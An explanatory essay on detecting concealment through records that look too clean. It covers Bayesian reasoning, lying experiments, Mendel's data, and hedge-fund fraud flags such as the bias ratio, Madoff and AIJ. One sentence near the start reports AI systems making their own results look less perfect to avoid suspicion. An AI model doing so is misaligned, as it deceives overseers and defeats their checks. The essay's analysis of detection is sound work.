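# Whether Sophisticated Deceivers Avoid Leaving a Record That Looks Too Clean

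## What a clean record is evidence of

A record lets people judge conduct they did not watch. Examples include a fund's monthly returns, a company's accounts, a laboratory's data, a hospital's count of incidents, and the transcript of what an AI system did. People who read records for a living mostly look for signs of trouble, but occasionally a record has drawn suspicion because it showed too few. The smooth returns of the American financier Bernard Madoff drew such suspicion years before his fund collapsed.

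A spotless record may come from good conduct honestly reported, from concealment, or from luck, since even a careless driver can go a year without a scratch. A concealer is a person, organisation or AI system that hides something and shapes its record to do so. A record is too clean when it shows less variation or fewer failures than honest conduct of the same kind would produce. A month without an accident is ordinary for a tram driver, but a thousand difficult operations without a complication would be strange for a surgeon.

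Crude concealers only remove their failures, while careful ones know that a record that is too clean looks suspicious, so they make theirs look ordinary. They might leave in some true failures or add a deliberate failure, which is a real or invented error, loss or poor result intended to make the rest of the record believable. Some AI systems have done something similar, making their own results look less perfect to avoid suspicion. The more concealers do this, the less an overseer can learn from the fact that a record is clean.

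### The likelihood ratio and the base rate

How much a spotless record should change an opinion depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is the share of concealers among the subjects under review. The likelihood ratio is the probability of such a record if the subject is concealing something, divided by its probability if the subject is honest.

Suppose that 100 of 2,000 subjects (5%) are concealers, all of them crude, and the other 1,900 are honest. If 10% of the honest subjects and 60% of the concealers have spotless records, an overseer who pulls every spotless record will have 250 files, 190 from honest subjects and 60 from concealers. A spotless record therefore raises the probability of concealment from 5% to 24%. That is a large rise, but the odds are still about three to one that the subject is honest.

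Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, give the general formula. With $p$ for the base rate and $L$ for the likelihood ratio, it becomes

$$P(\text{concealer} \mid \text{spotless}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/L}.$$

Here $L$ is 60% divided by 10%, or 6, and the formula gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/6) = 0.24. If the base rate $p$ were 1%, the result would be 5.7%, and if it were 20%, the result would be 60%. Nobody knows $p$ with much confidence for hidden misconduct, because counts of known cases leave out people who concealed theirs successfully.

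Now suppose some concealers are careful and match the honest rate of 10%. If half of them do, the 50 crude concealers supply 30 spotless records and the 50 careful ones supply 5, so concealers account for 35 of the 225 spotless records. If all of them do, concealers account for 10 of 200, which is the 5% the overseer started with. If concealers overcorrect, and only 2% of them leave a spotless record, then a spotless record would be evidence against concealment.

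| Behaviour of the 100 concealers | Spotless concealers | Spotless honest subjects | Likelihood ratio | Probability of concealment, spotless record | Probability of concealment, blemished record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crude | 60 | 190 | 6 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Half careful | 35 | 190 | 3.5 | 16% | 3.7% |
| All careful | 10 | 190 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Overcorrecting | 2 | 190 | 0.2 | 1% | 5.4% |

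As the last column shows, a few blemishes are good evidence of honesty when concealers are crude, cutting the probability of concealment by more than half, but they are no evidence of it when concealers are careful. Overcorrection by concealers helps the overseer little in practice, because nearly everyone has a blemished record and a blemish raises the probability of concealment only from 5% to 5.4%.

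The honest subjects behave identically in all four rows, and a spotless file looks the same in each. Only the concealers' conduct changes, so the overseer has to estimate it from other evidence. That evidence is usually past cases, which overrepresent the people who were easy to catch. An overseer who takes the 60% from a list of exposed frauds is probably taking it from crude concealers, and will therefore trust the flag too much.

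### People who spoil a record a little

Some people lie by less than they could without being taught to. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the result. A report of 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters could not check any single report, but they knew that honest reports would put about 16.7% of people at each payoff. Among 389 first-time participants, 35.0% claimed the top payoff of 5 francs and 27.2% claimed 4. The excess at 4 must come from people who lied but did not claim the maximum. *Lies in Disguise* estimates that about a fifth of participants lied to the full extent, about a fifth lied partially and 39% were honest.

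The disguise works best on people who have not thought about it. When the experimenters asked another group to guess what participants had reported, 25 of the 41 newcomers did not expect an excess of 4s, compared with only 6 of the 19 people who had taken part before.

The partial liars were not necessarily being strategic, though. In one version of the experiment, participants put their leftover coins in sealed envelopes and dropped them anonymously in a box, so the experimenter could not learn who had claimed what. Partial lying continued, and the pattern of claims did not differ significantly from the ordinary version. Some of these people may have been protecting their own self-image. Many people also made more extreme claims with practice when they had nothing to fear. Among the 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming the full 5 francs rose from 31.5% to 52.3%. The experiment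 is good evidence that moderate lying comes naturally, but weaker evidence about what people do when they expect someone to test the record.

Honest people shape their records too. In *Lying to appear honest* (2020), participants played a game of chance for money, and those who privately received a very large number of wins reported fewer than they had, giving up money to avoid looking like liars. Other people did suspect such high reports. This behavior changes the likelihood ratio by making spotless records less common among honest people. If half of the 190 honest subjects with spotless records in the example added a small blemish, and the concealers still left theirs spotless, the overseer would have 95 spotless records from honest subjects and 60 from concealers. The probability that a spotless record came from a concealer would rise from 24% to 39%, so the honest subjects who had left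 their true records alone would face more suspicion.

### When concealers know the test

If overseers become known for singling out spotless records, crude concealers have a reason to become careful. To move from the first row of the table to the third, 50 of the 60 concealers with spotless records need one blemish each, and they will add it if doing so is easy and does them little harm. The flag then works only against concealers who cannot imitate an ordinary record or would lose too much by doing so. For example, someone who makes up figures by hand may not know what ordinary variation looks like, while a fund manager may know but have clients who pay for a record with no losing months.

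Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, work out the role of this cost in a model of an employer who has a worker on probation. The worker is a good type or a bad type. Good types always make an effort. Bad types can shirk for free or imitate the good type at a cost of $c$ per unit of time. The employer chooses how intensively to test. A pass, which only effort can produce, arrives at rate $\lambda_G$ and leads to hiring; a fail, which only shirking can produce, arrives at rate $\lambda_B$ and leads to firing. Write $H$ for what the worker gains if hired, $F$ for the payoff if fired and $V$ for the value of remaining on probation. A bad type then has no reason to imitate as long as

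$$\lambda_G (H - V) + \lambda_B (V - F) \le c.$$

The left side is the benefit of imitation, which comes from gaining a chance of promotion and avoiding the chance of dismissal. A more intensive test raises this benefit. Once the benefit exceeds $c$, the bad type does better by imitating, and the evidence stops separating the two types. The cost of imitation therefore limits how much a test can reveal, and an employer who tries to exceed that limit learns less. When the cost of imitation is low and the cost of probation is high, the employer in the model does best to hire or fire at once, without testing.

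*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014), a signal processing paper, measures the same ceiling in a different unit. It considers an attacker who alters data from one source to pass as data from another, within a limit on the average alteration per entry. It defines a security margin, the largest limit at which a defender can still tell the sources apart with error rates that shrink towards zero as the data grow longer. This margin equals the least average change that turns one distribution of values into the other. Suppose honest funds lose money in 10% of months and a concealer's invented figures show no losses. The concealer has to alter 10% of the months to match. A long enough record will expose a concealer that can alter only 5%, but no length of record will expose one that can alter 12%, at least if the defender counts how often each value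 occurs and ignores the order, as in this model.

Overseers can plan for imitation. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies an approver whose applicants can covertly falsify what goes into the test. The best tests set a stricter standard than the approver needs and give applicants who fall short some chance of approval, so they have less reason to falsify. The drawback is that applicants who meet the real standard also falsify, to clear the higher bar. Under such a test, evidence that someone has falsified a record does not by itself show that the subject is bad.

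Higher stakes may not always make records less informative. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in both their natural behaviour and their skill at gaming, and finds that as the stakes rise, a signal reveals more about the skill and less about the behaviour. But the working paper *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test either as a low-stakes school exam or for admission to the country's top universities. Under high stakes, the gaps between rich and poor students widened, which fits with wealthier students preparing for the test, yet the scores became more informative about how students later did in college. This is probably because students who are good at preparing for an exam also tend to do well at university. Skill at faking a record has no such connection with honesty, so the Brazilian result offers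 little reassurance to an overseer checking for concealment.

A concealer who can imitate an ordinary record may still be unable to produce better evidence, and its absence can be informative. Chikina and Pegden imagine villagers who photograph the animals of a nearby forest. If their museum holds dozens of blurry pictures of one creature and no clear one, that creature is less likely to exist than one nobody has photographed, because the blurry pictures show that people looked for it. This holds only if interest in different creatures varies widely and better evidence is easy to get, and the model contains no deceivers. But the reasoning also applies to a subject who keeps supplying pages of a clean record when a single letter from an independent bank would settle the matter.

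### When agreement lowers confidence

The 2,000 files were either spotless or not, whereas real records build up entry by entry. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that when there is a small chance of a hidden fault in the whole procedure, another favourable entry can reduce support instead of adding to it.

Their main example is the police identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a row of people. They take their error rates from an earlier experiment with simulated crimes. When the culprit was present, witnesses missed them 48% of the time, so a guilty suspect has a 52% chance of being picked. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody. Spread over six people, that gives an innocent suspect a 13.3% chance of being picked. They then assume that 1% of parades are biased, for instance because the suspect stands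 out, and that each witness in a biased parade has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. They set the probability of guilt before any witness chooses at 50%.

With these inputs, one identification raises the probability of guilt to about 79%, and three unanimous ones raise it to about 94%, the highest it can get. It falls to 88% with five and 59% with ten. This happens because all ten witnesses would pick a guilty suspect in only about one in 700 fair parades, but would pick the suspect in about a third of biased ones. Ten unanimous identifications therefore raise the chance that the parade was biased from 1% to about 83%, and a biased parade provides no information about guilt. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

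The probability falls back towards 50% because it started there. If the police had started at 80%, it would fall back towards 80%. A biased parade is equally likely whether the suspect is innocent or guilty, so it only cancels the testimony. Concealment is worse for the subject under review because it is more likely if they are guilty. A clean record can therefore push confidence in someone's honesty below its starting point, as in the first row of the table, where it fell from 95% to 76%.

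The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also titled *Too good to be true*, did not believe the claim about police line-ups as a news article had reported it. He suspected that it was "leaning heavily on some independence assumption" and noted that the paper had no data on line-ups. He found the mathematics interesting and somewhat relevant to real problems, but was disturbed by how readily people applied it to particular real situations.

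He is largely right about the data. The witness error rates come from an experiment, but the 1% and the 90% are assumptions, and the curve bends because of them. Gunn and colleagues model only fair parades and highly biased ones. They concede that real bias would come in degrees and that they lack the data to do better. They also suspect that fault rates below 1% are too optimistic.

The model assumes that witnesses in a fair parade err independently. A reader commenting under Gelman's post observed that a single striking feature of the suspect could mislead all the witnesses at once, even if nobody had done anything wrong. In the extreme case, where every witness repeats the first one's choice, unanimity is certain and therefore uninformative. The probability of guilt then stays at 79% whether there is one witness or ten, rather than rising or falling with the number of witnesses as it does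 in the model.

So the turning point at three witnesses depends on the model and should not be applied in court. The limit on confidence is more robust, and it also appears in the paper's example of cryptographic software, which checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a test that catches a non-prime at least 75% of the time. In theory, 64 repetitions cut the chance of error to $2^{-128}$. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that after the program has spent a month in ordinary memory, there is a chance of about $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ that a stray error has made it accept every number, and more repetitions cannot reduce the chance of error below that figure.

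The same caution applies to long clean records. Suppose the spotless records in the first example cover two years, and the next two years are also spotless. If the two periods are independent, 1% of honest subjects and 36% of crude concealers will have spotless records in both, so the likelihood ratio is 36 and the probability of concealment is 65%. If the periods are strongly correlated, because the same steady business and calm market lie behind all four years, nearly every subject with a spotless first half will also have a spotless second half. The ratio then stays close to 6 and the probability close to 24%. How much the second two years add to the evidence therefore depends on how strongly one honest year resembles the next.

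## Testing a record for too little variation

An overseer who suspects that a record is too clean can test it in four steps. She works out what honest conduct would have produced, chooses a measure of variation, calculates how often an honest record would vary so little, and adjusts for the number of records she has searched. The result depends heavily on the first step, which is seldom as easy as it was with Gregor Mendel's peas, where a theory of heredity supplied the expected numbers.

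### Mendel's peas

In one of the pea-breeding experiments he published in 1866, Mendel crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones and let the offspring fertilise themselves. His theory predicts three round seeds for every wrinkled one in the next generation. Among 7,324 seeds he counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, 19 seeds away from an exact 3:1 split. Because the type of each seed depends on chance, honest counts should differ from the exact ratio by some amount, and probability theory gives the typical size of that difference.

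The British statistician R. A. Fisher measured these misses with the chi-square statistic,

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E},$$

where $O$ is an observed count and $E$ the expected one. For the round and wrinkled seeds it is 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or 0.26. If the theory is right and the counts are honest, its average value equals the number of degrees of freedom, meaning the number of counts that can vary freely once the total is fixed. Here that number is 1, because the round count determines the wrinkled one. Both the statistics and the degrees of freedom of separate experiments can be added up, so many unremarkable results can make one strong test.

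Researchers normally look for a large chi-square, which means that a theory fits badly. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered*, looked for a small one, reasoning that people who invent data tend to keep them too close to the expected values because "most men underestimate the frequency of large deviations arising by chance". *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (Pires and Branco, 2010) reproduces his results, and the last column below restates them as the chance that honest data would fit at least as well.

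| Experiments | Expected chi-square | Mendel's chi-square | Chance of so close a fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.14 | 5% |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.17 | 26% |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.81 | 6% |
| Composition of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.67 | 0.13% |
| Three traits together | 26 | 15.32 | 5% |
| Single plants given as examples | 20 | 12.49 | 10% |
| All | 84 | 41.61 | 0.007% |

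Only Mendel's egg and pollen experiments look strange by themselves. Together, all his experiments have about half the expected chi-square, and Fisher put the chance of so close a fit at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco simulated the experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000. When they instead tested whether the 84 separate results were spread as chance would predict, they got about 4 in 1,000. Both of their tests suggest too little variation, but the first probability is about 200 times smaller than the second, so an overseer should choose her test before she sees the record.

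Fisher also noticed that some of Mendel's numbers agreed with the wrong prediction. To find out whether a plant with the dominant form of a trait would breed true, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and classed it as pure if all ten showed that form. Each offspring of a hybrid has a 75% chance of showing it, so 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of hybrids would pass as pure. Among the 600 plants he tested this way, he should have found about 222 that appeared pure. He reported 201, almost exactly the 200 expected if the test made no mistakes. The three-trait experiment shows a similar gap, and Fisher calculated that chance would produce both gaps only once in 444 trials.

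A record that matches a mistaken expectation is a different kind of evidence from one that fits too closely. A person who adjusts a record aims at what he thinks honest conduct would produce, so an overseer who understands the process better can compare the record with both the true expectation and the mistaken one. But she needs to know the procedure. Fisher conceded that most of the discrepancy in Mendel's three-trait experiment would disappear if Mendel had grown fifteen offspring per plant, although he doubted that the monastery garden had room for them.

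### Innocent reasons for a close fit

Fisher concluded that someone had falsified the data of most of the experiments, but he did not accuse Mendel. He suggested that an assistant "who knew too well what was expected" might have deceived him. As a student in 1911, Fisher had proposed that Mendel unconsciously classified doubtful plants in favour of his theory. By 1936 he thought such bias could have affected the sorting of misshapen or discoloured seeds, but could not explain the results of the experiments that classified whole plants.

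Later writers have suggested that Mendel stopped counting when a ratio looked good, discarded plants that he thought stray pollen had contaminated, or published only his best experiments. It has also been suggested that the way pollen forms might make honest counts vary less than independent draws would. Pires and Branco reject all these explanations because each conflicts with the biology, the statistics or Mendel's own account.

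"A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy" proposes that Mendel repeated an experiment when the result fitted badly and reported the better of the two attempts. The model assumes he did this whenever the fit was among the worst 20% expected by chance. A fit bad enough to occur in one experiment in 20 would then appear in only one report in 400, because both attempts would have to fit that badly. Under this rule, the chance of an overall fit at least as close as Mendel's rises from 2 in 100,000 to about 34%.

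The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Pires and Branco chose the 20% figure because it best fits the data they want to explain. Mendel mentioned further experiments without giving their numbers, but in the one case where he described repeating an experiment because of a poor fit, he published both results, 60:40 and then 65:35. The model also treats 2:1 as the correct ratio, so it does not account for the hybrids that were misclassified as pure.

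Even so, the model shows that a low chi-square proves little by itself. Fisher's calculation makes it very hard to believe that Mendel reported every count exactly as it came out. But it cannot distinguish invention from selective reporting, and Mendel's theory was right in either case.

### Counting a fund's losses

No theory predicts how often an honest hedge fund, a private investment fund for institutions and wealthy people, should lose money. The overseer has to estimate that from comparable funds. Suppose that honest funds of a certain kind lose money in 30% of months, and that one fund reports only 5 losing months in 60, where 18 would be typical. If the months are independent, the chance that an honest fund reports 5 or fewer is

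$$P(X \le 5) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{60}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{60-k} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about one in 20,000.

This figure depends heavily on the assumed 30% loss rate. If comparable funds lose money in 20% of months, the chance is 1.2%. If they lose money in 10% of months, it is 44%, and the record would not be suspicious. The calculation also assumes that each month's result is independent. If the three months of each quarter always rise or fall together, the fund effectively has 20 results instead of 60, and the chance at a 30% loss rate becomes 0.8%, about 150 times the first answer.

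The right probability also depends on how the overseer found the fund. If she chose it before she saw its returns, one in 20,000 is correct. If she searched 10,000 honest funds for the smoothest record, she had a 39% chance of finding at least one with 5 or fewer losses. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the search below 5%, she would have to flag only funds with 3 or fewer losses.

### The hedge fund flags

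In 2012 the finance researchers Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool published a set of flags for suspicious patterns in hedge fund returns. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bilney, 2013) describes the flags as a way to help find funds that overvalue their assets, misrepresent themselves or run Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money.

One warning sign is too few negative returns. A manager who makes up returns has little reason to report losses, but an honest fund that lends money and collects regular interest may also have few.

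Repeated returns can also suggest invented figures, since people who make up numbers may reuse them. But honest funds also report the same return more than once, and steady funds do so more often. If monthly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the fund reports them to two decimal places, 60 months will contain about 2.5 matching pairs. With a standard deviation of half a point, they will contain about 10. An overseer who applies the same limit on matches to both funds will mostly be measuring their volatility.

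A kink at zero means that a fund reports many small gains and suspiciously few small losses. A manager who values his own holdings can often turn a return of −0.1% into +0.1%. Bollen and Pool (2009), in *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns*, found such a kink in the combined returns of many funds, among funds of all ages and both live and defunct ones. Fees could explain part of it. If a fund deducts 20% of each month's gain as a performance fee, its gains shrink towards zero while its losses don't change, which makes returns just above zero 25% more common than returns just below. But the kink was absent in the three months leading up to an audit, which is much better evidence of misreporting than the kink alone, because neither fees nor skill at avoiding losses should disappear when an auditor is due.

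The benchmark flag picks out funds whose returns have no detectable relation to any market index or investment strategy. Returns from real holdings usually have such a relation, so its absence may mean the returns were invented. But honest funds can be flagged too, because some are marketed as independent of the market, and a short record may not contain enough data to detect a weak relation.

A hedge fund manager who reports gains at once but spreads a loss over several months creates a correlation between one month's return and the next, mainly after bad months. Bollen and Pool (2008), in *Conditional Return Smoothing in the Hedge Fund Industry*, found that this pattern was related to the size and volatility of investors' cash flows, as one would expect if managers feared withdrawals. They also found that it tended to precede fraud.

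Bollen tested five of the flags by comparing 195 "problem" funds with 8,575 others, according to Vanderbilt University's *How to Catch a Hedge Fund Cheater* (2011). Vanderbilt's *Study Supports SEC Approach to Detecting Hedge Fund Fraud* (2010) reports that the benchmark flag picked out 51% of the funds charged with reporting violations and 23% of the non-problem funds, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The 51% covers only funds charged with reporting violations, not all 195 problem funds, and excludes violators who escaped detection.

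### Fifteen frauds and 223 false alarms

Suppose an overseer applies the benchmark flag to 1,000 funds, of which 30 are fraudulent, and that the published rates hold.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 223 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 747 | 762 |

A flagged fund has a 6.4% chance of being fraudulent, compared with 3% before the test. The test misses half the frauds, and an unflagged fund still has a 1.9% chance of being fraudulent.

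Bollen suggested that some of the flagged non-problem funds might be frauds that nobody had charged yet. A few probably were, but the flag would still have a high false-alarm rate. If 3% of the non-problem funds were undetected frauds and the flag caught 51% of them, it would still flag 22% of the honest ones.

Combining flags helps if they are independent. A fund that triggered two independent flags, each with these rates, would have a 13% chance of being fraudulent. In practice the flags overlap, since turning small losses into small gains produces both a kink at zero and a shortage of negative returns. If the overseer instead treats any single flag as suspicious, false alarms become more common. With five independent flags that each pick out 10% of honest funds, 41% of honest funds would trigger at least one.

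A stricter threshold can work much better if the overseer knows what honest funds' records look like. If all 970 honest funds lose money in 30% of months, the chance that any of them reports losses in 5 or fewer of 60 months is about 5%. If even one of the 30 frauds had such a record, a fund flagged by this threshold would have about a 95% chance of being fraudulent. But suppose that, unknown to the overseer, 50 of the honest funds follow a steadier strategy and lose money in only 20% of months. The chance that a flagged fund is fraudulent then falls to about 61%.

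It is hard to tell from the published rates whether managers have since learned to avoid the flags, because the problem funds had mostly reported their returns before the flags were public and had little reason to avoid them. A proper test would compare funds charged before publication with funds charged for later conduct, and check whether the share flagged fell more than it did among other funds. The closest evidence is the missing kink before audits, which suggests that managers report differently when they expect a check. If fraudulent funds adapted until only 23% of them triggered the benchmark flag, it would no longer help identify them.

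### The bias ratio

Adil Abdulali, a risk manager at the investment firm Protégé Partners, invented a simpler measure that concentrates on returns near zero. The bias ratio is

$$\text{BR} = \frac{\text{number of returns from } 0 \text{ to } +s}{1 + \text{number of returns from } -s \text{ to just below } 0},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the fund's returns. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. A fund with 24 small gains and 15 small losses scores 24/16, or 1.5. If the manager nudges 11 of those losses above zero, the score becomes 35/5, or 7, ignoring any slight change in $s$.

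*The Madoff Case* (Douady, Abdulali and Adlerberg, 2009) reports that most of the roughly 2,300 equity hedge funds in a large database scored between 1 and 3 on this measure. Bayou, a fund that admitted in 2005 to making up its returns, scored 6. Beacon Hill, whose fraud came to light in 2002, scored 7, and a fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff scored between 6 and 7. Only 20 funds in the database looked suspicious, and 6 of them were known frauds. Finding 6 known frauds with the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return relative to risk, required flagging 78 funds.

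The six out of 20 represent only one fraud, because all six were Madoff's fund or funds that fed money into it. Douady and colleagues were also writing two months after Madoff's arrest, when the fraud was already known. Their paper came from Riskdata, a company that marketed the ratio, and Abdulali was one of its authors.

Another weakness of the comparison with Beacon Hill is that it traded mortgage-backed securities, which can be hard to price, while the funds it was compared with traded shares. Riskdata reports in *Return Smoothing Practices*, an article in The Hedge Fund Journal, that a substantial fraction of funds holding very illiquid securities smooth their returns. Some of this smoothing is lawful, so a score of 7 is less surprising in a mortgage fund than in a share fund. The fair comparison would be with other mortgage funds.

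### What a flag justifies

How an overseer should respond to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An investor who skips all 238 flagged funds still has 762 to choose from, and skipping an honest fund does her little harm. A regulator who brought charges against all 238 would be wrong about 15 times in 16, so for the regulator a flag justifies only a closer look. Vanderbilt University's *Five cheats for catching hedge fund cheaters* (2010) recommends the flags for much the same purpose, to help advisers find investments that need "especially careful due diligence".

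The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used unusual returns in roughly this way, through a programme called the Aberrational Performance Inquiry. Vedder Price's *Recent SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Shift to More Proactive Approach* describes one of the first cases that appear to have come from it, in which the SEC alleged that a portfolio manager supplied fictional prices and conspired with two European brokers to inflate his fund's returns. Financier Worldwide's *SEC aberrational performance inquiry using data-driven tools to uncover adviser misconduct* reports another, in which the SEC accused the fund manager Yorkville of withholding adverse information from its auditor. Neither charge depends on the returns being smooth. The cases are also a poor test of the screening because they include only its successes. Estimating its false-alarm rate would require knowing how many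 honest funds the SEC also examined.

AIJ Investment Advisors, a small Tokyo firm that managed money for company pension funds, claimed a total return of 241% from 2002. In 2009 a newsletter from a Japanese credit-rating company warned of its "unnaturally stable" returns in a falling market. The newsletter did not name the firm, but most pension specialists could have recognised it from the description. The warning was right, but too few people followed it up. After AIJ collapsed in 2012, Bollen called this kind of warning "a reliable predictor of the risk of fraud", according to Vanderbilt University's *Do not ignore signs of hedge fund fraud* (2012). That overstates the reliability of such warnings if the benchmark flag is typical, and AIJ is weak evidence for the claim because nobody would be discussing the newsletter if the fund had been honest.

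AIJ's president, Kazuhiko Asakawa, made up the fund's value from his own view of the market, according to the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission's *Recommendation for Administrative Action based on Findings of the Inspection of AIJ* (2012). He later received a 15-year prison sentence. The Commission's reference material (2012) compares his figures with those of the fund's trustee bank. In March 2009, AIJ reported net assets of ¥178.6 billion, while the bank reported ¥78.0 billion. Two years later, AIJ reported ¥209.0 billion and the bank ¥25.1 billion. The fund made no profit on derivatives in any of the nine years to March 2011 and lost ¥109.2 billion on them in total.

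A pension fund that took the 2009 warning seriously could not have proved fraud from the returns, but it could have demanded the trustee bank's valuation or the investment fund's audit report. The bank sent its valuations to a management company that Asakawa controlled, and a request for the audit report was refused.

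## Investors and overseers who ask for smooth records

Kazuhiko Asakawa could have reported a few bad years at AIJ. A manager who invents a fund's value can invent losses as easily as gains, and the newsletter's warning in 2009 gave him a good reason to do so. But a deceiver who knows that a record looks too clean may still keep it that way, because the people who judge it reward smoothness.

### The price of a believable record

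Investors often compare funds by the Sharpe ratio,

$$S = \frac{R - r}{\sigma},$$

where $R$ is the fund's return, $r$ is the risk-free rate that an investor could earn on safe government debt, and $\sigma$ is the volatility, or standard deviation, of the returns. Suppose a fund that makes up its figures reports a return of 10% a year and a volatility of 3% when the risk-free rate is 4%. Its Sharpe ratio is 6/3, or 2. If honest funds with the same return have a volatility of 12%, the concealer could report that instead, but its ratio would fall to 0.5. It would then look like any other fund, and clients who came for steady returns, as many of Madoff's did, would leave. A Ponzi scheme cannot survive many departures.

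The concealer could also add less noise than it would take to match the volatility of honest funds. If the noise averages zero and is uncorrelated with the returns already reported, the variances add, so noise with a standard deviation of $n$ raises the volatility from 3% to $\sqrt{3^2 + n^2}$. The table below shows the results, assuming that monthly returns are independent and follow a bell curve. Under the same assumptions, honest funds with a volatility of 12% would lose money in about 40% of months.

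| Added noise | Total volatility | Sharpe ratio | Typical losing months in 60 | Chance that an honest fund has so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 2.0 | 10 | 0.007% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 1.9 | 11 | 0.02% |
| 3% | 4.2% | 1.4 | 15 | 0.9% |
| 5.2% | 6% | 1.0 | 19 | 10% |
| 11.6% | 12% | 0.5 | 24 | 52% |

One point of noise barely lowers the Sharpe ratio or improves the disguise. With 5.2 points, the fund would probably pass a check on its number of losing months, since one honest fund in ten has that few. It would still fail a direct test of volatility, because 60 months of honest returns would almost never show only half the expected volatility. To pass both tests, the fund has to give up most of its advantage over honest funds.

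Clients therefore limit how much noise the concealer can add. If they insist on a Sharpe ratio of at least $S_{\min}$, the fund can report a volatility of at most $(R - r)/S_{\min}$. For this fund, the limit is 6% if clients want a ratio of 1. The concealer could raise the limit by inventing a higher return. A return of 28% with a volatility of 12% would restore the ratio to 2. But the concealer owes its clients whatever it reports. After five years at 28%, a client who put in $100 million would expect $344 million, compared with $161 million at 10%.

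Fear of withdrawals seems to be one reason hedge fund managers delay reporting losses. But Bollen and Krepely (2006), in *A screen for fraudulent return smoothing in the hedge fund industry*, found the pattern this leaves in only about 5% of funds. They also describe how currency options traders at National Australia Bank entered false transactions to meet the profit targets that determined their pay. Over 15 months, the desk reported a profit in five months when it had lost money. In four other months it reported less than it had earned, to offset earlier overstatements. The bank announced losses of 360 million Australian dollars in January 2004.

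### What executives would give up

Many executives of ordinary companies would also sacrifice some company value for smooth earnings. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed senior finance executives at 401 companies and interviewed 20 executives at length. If cash flows stayed the same, 96.9% preferred smooth earnings to bumpy ones. Of 302 respondents from public companies, 52% would sacrifice a small amount of value to avoid bumpy earnings, 24% a moderate amount, 2% a large amount and 22% none.

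The executives mostly had investors in mind. Of the respondents, 88.7% agreed that investors see smooth earnings as less risky, and 79.7% agreed that smooth earnings are easier to predict. Only 24.3% agreed that smooth earnings clarify a company's true performance, while 26.0% disagreed. One executive said in an interview that his firm had unexpectedly gained $400 million from the sale of a company. It bought financial contracts that let it report $40 million in each of the next ten quarters instead. The cost of the contracts left the firm slightly poorer.

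A company that refuses to smooth its earnings may look worse than it is. Executives told Graham and colleagues that the market expects most firms to be able to "find the money" to reach an earnings target. If a firm misses by a cent or two, investors may conclude that it had no reserves left and must have a hidden problem. This conclusion is reasonable if nearly every firm smooths, but a firm that simply reports what happened suffers for it. The executives also described division managers who earned a reputation as "no surprise guys" by leaving slack in their budgets, and whose superiors rewarded them for it. The figures may therefore already be smooth when they reach the person who prepares the accounts.

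Only 10.4% of the people approached took part in the survey, and those who did may have repeated what they learned in business school or misjudged what their firms would do. Two-thirds of the 78% would make only a small sacrifice, and the answers don't include amounts. Still, executives have little reason to exaggerate their willingness to waste shareholders' money, so the survey is good evidence that the pressure exists, though weaker evidence of how much it changes reported earnings.

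Little of this smoothing involves fraud. Fifteen of the 20 executives interviewed thought that every company would or should take steps to reach its targets, provided it kept to accounting rules and the sacrifice was not too large. These steps include delaying maintenance or persuading customers to order early. The accounts are still accurate, but management has steered the business towards a steady result. An overseer who sees only the earnings cannot easily tell such a company from one that invented the same figures.

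### Investors who would rather not see the volatility

Investors in private funds may want smoothing even when they know about it. Bob Maynard, the chief investment officer of Idaho's public pension fund, told a workshop in 2015 that his actuaries and accountants would accept the smoothing in private equity accounts. "It may be phony happiness, but we just want to think we are happy," he said.

*Catering and Return Manipulation in Private Equity* (Jackson, Ling and Naranjo, 2023) quotes him and tests the idea on 448 private funds that own commercial property. Their managers estimate the value of the buildings each quarter, whereas the stock market prices the shares of listed property companies continuously. Annual volatility was 11.4% for an index of private property funds and 20.9% for an index of listed property companies. If the two indexes earned the same return, the private one would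 have a Sharpe ratio about 83% higher.

Part of this gap may be innocent. An appraiser who relies on past sales is slow to register a fall in prices, and share prices may swing more than the buildings' value does. Jackson and colleagues found that only about a third of a change in listed prices reached the private funds' values within a year, mostly after the first quarter. To look for a motive, they compared funds that made up a large part of their investors' portfolios with funds that made up a small part, reasoning that managers of the first group could do more to please their investors.

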